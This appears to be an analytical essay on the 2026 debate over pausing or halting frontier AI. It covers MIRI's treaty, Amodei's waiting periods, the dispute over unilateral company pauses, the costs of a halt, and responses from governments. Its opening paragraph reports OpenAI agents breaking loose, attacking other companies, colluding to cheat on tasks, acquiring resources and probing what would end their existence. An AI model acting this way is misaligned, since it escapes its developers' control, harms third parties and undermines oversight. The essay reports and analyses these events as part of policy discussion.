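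Much of Yudkowsky and his colleagues' account of 2026 is about AI agents acting against their makers' wishes. They say that agents at OpenAI began to break loose in May and were attacking other companies by July, and that OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and not completely. They also cite the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who described groups of agents that worked together to cheat on tasks, get hold of resources and find out what would end their existence.

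This episode fits the book's argument better than a chatbot flattering its users does. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that systems with almost any goal will seek resources and avoid shutdown, and these agents at least sought resources while pursuing ordinary tasks. But OpenAI could still wipe the agents and start again, so the episode supports their claims about motives more than their claim that people would lose.

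They have not softened their demands. In December 2025, MIRI (2025) wrote that the world had to stop the race to superintelligence and that this would require international coordination. The following June, MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) recommended its sample treaty and said that, of the policies MIRI had compared, only a global halt did not carry an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. Soares's essay *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026), published the day before the anniversary post, urged people to act on the warning signs at once.

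MIRI is small for an organization seeking a global halt. At the end of 2025 it had about seven people working on communications, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and it expected to spend around $8 million in 2026. It reported that several members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking, but said it did not know how much of this would lead to action.

### A pause first, then a deal with China

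Among the groups that forecast AI progress, the AI Futures Project comes closest to Yudkowsky's position. Eli Lifland (2026) sets out its plan in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. American companies would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious. The US government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The group suggests two models for the deal, one of which is the MIRI team's draft treaty.

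If China refused, the group would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead, while trying to slow China down. MIRI disagrees because it thinks no version of that race would be safe.

Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, because nobody is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States cannot take that long unless China slows down too. A pause also matters for security, because Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself.

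The plan calls for companies to stop before there is a treaty because of how soon AI is forecast to take over AI research. If that happens in 2027, a treaty that diplomats began negotiating now would come too late unless something else slowed the companies first. Under the MIRI team's timetable, inspectors would not finish registering the smaller clusters until the agreement's second year.

### Amodei's waiting periods

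Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow development without stopping it. In an essay of 30 November 2026, he called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

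His essay still calls for substantial regulation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block any release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

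His main proposal against runaway self-improvement is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models, and an agency could extend the wait. In the calculation that reached superintelligence in twelve months, the later rounds of improvement took weeks and then days. Under this rule, each round would take at least 60 days.

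Lifland likes the idea and has estimated the delay it would cause if it applied to every improvement throughout the takeoff.

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain estimates. The delay grows because each round of improvement adds another wait, so the rule has the most effect in the fastest part of an explosion. But even the longer version would add only a few months, while the AI Futures Project thinks people need years. Companies might also avoid the rule by releasing many small improvements, none "significantly" better than the last.

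Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment and is delaying its next large training run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that the training delay will put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the run can start later with better methods. OpenAI has also called for pacing but has not said what it will do, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

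Amodei's plan is much easier to adopt than a halt, and the evaluators and testers would be useful whatever came later. Its weak point is the claim that these measures are enough. In Yudkowsky's view, waiting 90 days between models helps only if people can find and fix a fatal flaw in that time, and nobody has shown that they can. An American waiting period would also leave Chinese companies free to continue, and Amodei says little about an agreement with China.

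### If one company stopped alone

In late October or early November, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued against a strategy he called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Its supporters want people at an AI company to stop building dangerous systems at once, whatever other companies do, and to warn the public. Mowshowitz (2026) makes clear in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause, but objects to people who campaign mainly or only for companies and employees to stop unilaterally.

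Alexander wants to keep another option open in case a global pause fails. The more careful companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as possible, use the lead to make it safer, and release it just before a less careful rival caught up. Decker agrees, because safety measures take time and money that only a company with a lead can spare. He expects that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks.

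Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum who has admired Alexander since his teens, was dismayed. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he says the plan amounts to the same thing as the openly nationalist case for an American lead. In both, people who consider themselves the good guys speed up a dangerous technology to have more room to behave well later. His comparison does not show that the plan would fail, but every leading company can use the same reasoning, and if they all do, none gets the lead the plan requires.

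Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which one leading company stops its frontier training and perhaps its smaller experiments on new abilities. The company moves the staff to alignment and products, invites others to join, and starts training again if they do not. A company can define such a pause to suit its own teams, which is much simpler than writing rules for a whole industry.

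Alexander's side could answer that a company should promise to stop only if the others do. Irving doubts this is easier to arrange. The company would have to judge from ambiguous signs whether its rivals were willing to stop, and companies rarely act on that kind of evidence.

Whether Irving's pause is worth trying depends on how much a failed attempt would raise the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a three-month pause by a careful company would lower that risk by 20 percentage points if others joined, but raise it by 2 points if nobody did, because the company would lose its lead. The company should then try if it thinks the chance of success is above about 9 percent. If losing the lead raised the risk by 20 points, it would need a 50 percent chance. Alexander's argument is therefore strongest for a company that is both well ahead of its rivals and much safer than they are. The leading companies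 are only months apart, which makes the lead less valuable.

Mowshowitz starts instead from the moral rule that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, unless they have an extremely good reason to continue, and should tell others to stop too. He also thinks employees who resign and raise the alarm have a clear effect. Yudkowsky's demand for a worldwide halt avoids much of this dispute, because no careful company would have to fall behind a careless one.

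### What a pause might cost

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be holding AI back considerably by now. He argues that opponents who admit people might need to slow down to survive, but refuse to prepare for it, are in effect planning to die. The policy he defends most firmly is to "build the brakes", so that governments can stop AI development if the evidence gets worse. This is less than the immediate halt MIRI wants.

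Carlsmith has also written carefully about how a halt could go wrong. Simply ordering everyone to stop is easier than letting researchers keep working on alignment and eventually build the next model, because an international body then has to decide when that model is safe. To judge a Chinese company's design, for example, American inspectors might have to learn how it works, and the company would worry about its secrets leaking. If everyone shares their secrets, a single organisation may end up controlling AI development, which would give it enormous power. A badly designed halt could also help authoritarian governments or provoke a political backlash. And if chips and ideas pile up during the halt, progress could be abrupt when it ends.

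In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), the pseudonymous wolajacy thinks a pause might never end. On this view, AI progress depends on steadily improving chips and a huge wave of investment. A pause would scare investors away, and their money would be very hard to win back. wolajacy considers a future without superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction and thinks humanity may never have a better chance to build it.

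Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about their forecasts, finds this fear hard to understand. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares people who hold it to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters think, people are unlikely to forget about it forever. She believes too little regulation would do far more harm than too much.

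Grace's argument about "never" is stronger. Investors might well leave during a halt with no fixed end, but that would only slow the restart, and wolajacy's argument requires that there be no restart at all. The stronger objection is that even a temporary halt would let people die whom a superintelligence could have saved. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. Preventing all of those deaths is about the most anyone could hope for from a safe superintelligence. Assuming it did, and leaving future generations aside, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, and a thirty-year delay if it lowers it by more than 22.

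At MIRI's risk estimate of over 90 percent, a thirty-year halt would easily be worth it if people used the time to solve alignment. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent should accept a halt of at most about thirteen years, and only if it removed the risk completely. People who care a great deal about future generations would wait longer. The length of a halt therefore matters as much as whether to begin one, but the two sides often argue only about whether to begin.

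### What governments and the public have done

The argument reached a mass audience on 9 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, describe a surge of public attention in the following days. Coxon's post did not say what anyone should do about the danger, and Forlini (2026) complained about this in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*.

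Amodei then published his first essay in favour of slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg agreed with him, according to The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026). All four wanted to slow development rather than halt it. The article also notes that the resulting regulation might suit Anthropic's business. That is a reason to check the details of the proposals, but it does not make the danger less real.

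Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further that month with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason reported in November 2026 that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. No other politician's proposal is closer to what Yudkowsky asks for. The bill has not become law, and it would bind only the United States, leaving Chinese companies free to catch up.

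Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This ban would still let people train larger models themselves, so it is less than a halt, but it directly targets the feedback loop. In early December, Newsweek reported that Sanders had called AI a national emergency and repeated the demand for a pause and a ban.

President Donald Trump rejected all of this in September. The Associated Press quoted him calling the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", and The Ringer quoted him complaining of "a SICK conspiracy against AI and Data Centers". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, shared Trump's worry that China would overtake the United States. Trump had also signed an executive order the previous December to stop states from regulating AI on their own, which is an obstacle to Jurkovic's plan for California.

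Trump set up an AI task force in October, and Reuters reported in early November that he did not mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave America far behind China. On 19 November, however, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. He did not support a pause or a halt in any of these statements.

China's government has not offered one either. *Beijing calls the AI slowdown a Cold War playbook* (Linford, 2026) reports that its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September essay as "fearmongering". But the essay had also urged Washington to hold China back, which gave Beijing an obvious reason to object. Its reaction is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to an offer in which both countries stopped on equal terms.

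On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", on the grounds that the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. The Next Web reported that the signatories included safety researchers, the psychologist Steven Pinker and some accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. Because the signatories disagree so much about AI, the statement is evidence of distrust in Anthropic but not of support for a halt.

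International declarations have asked for even less. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

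Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He did not ask for a halt. If countries met his deadline, they would have a framework in November 2027. By then, according to most of the AI Futures Project's estimates, AI would already be able to do AI research without people or would be about to.
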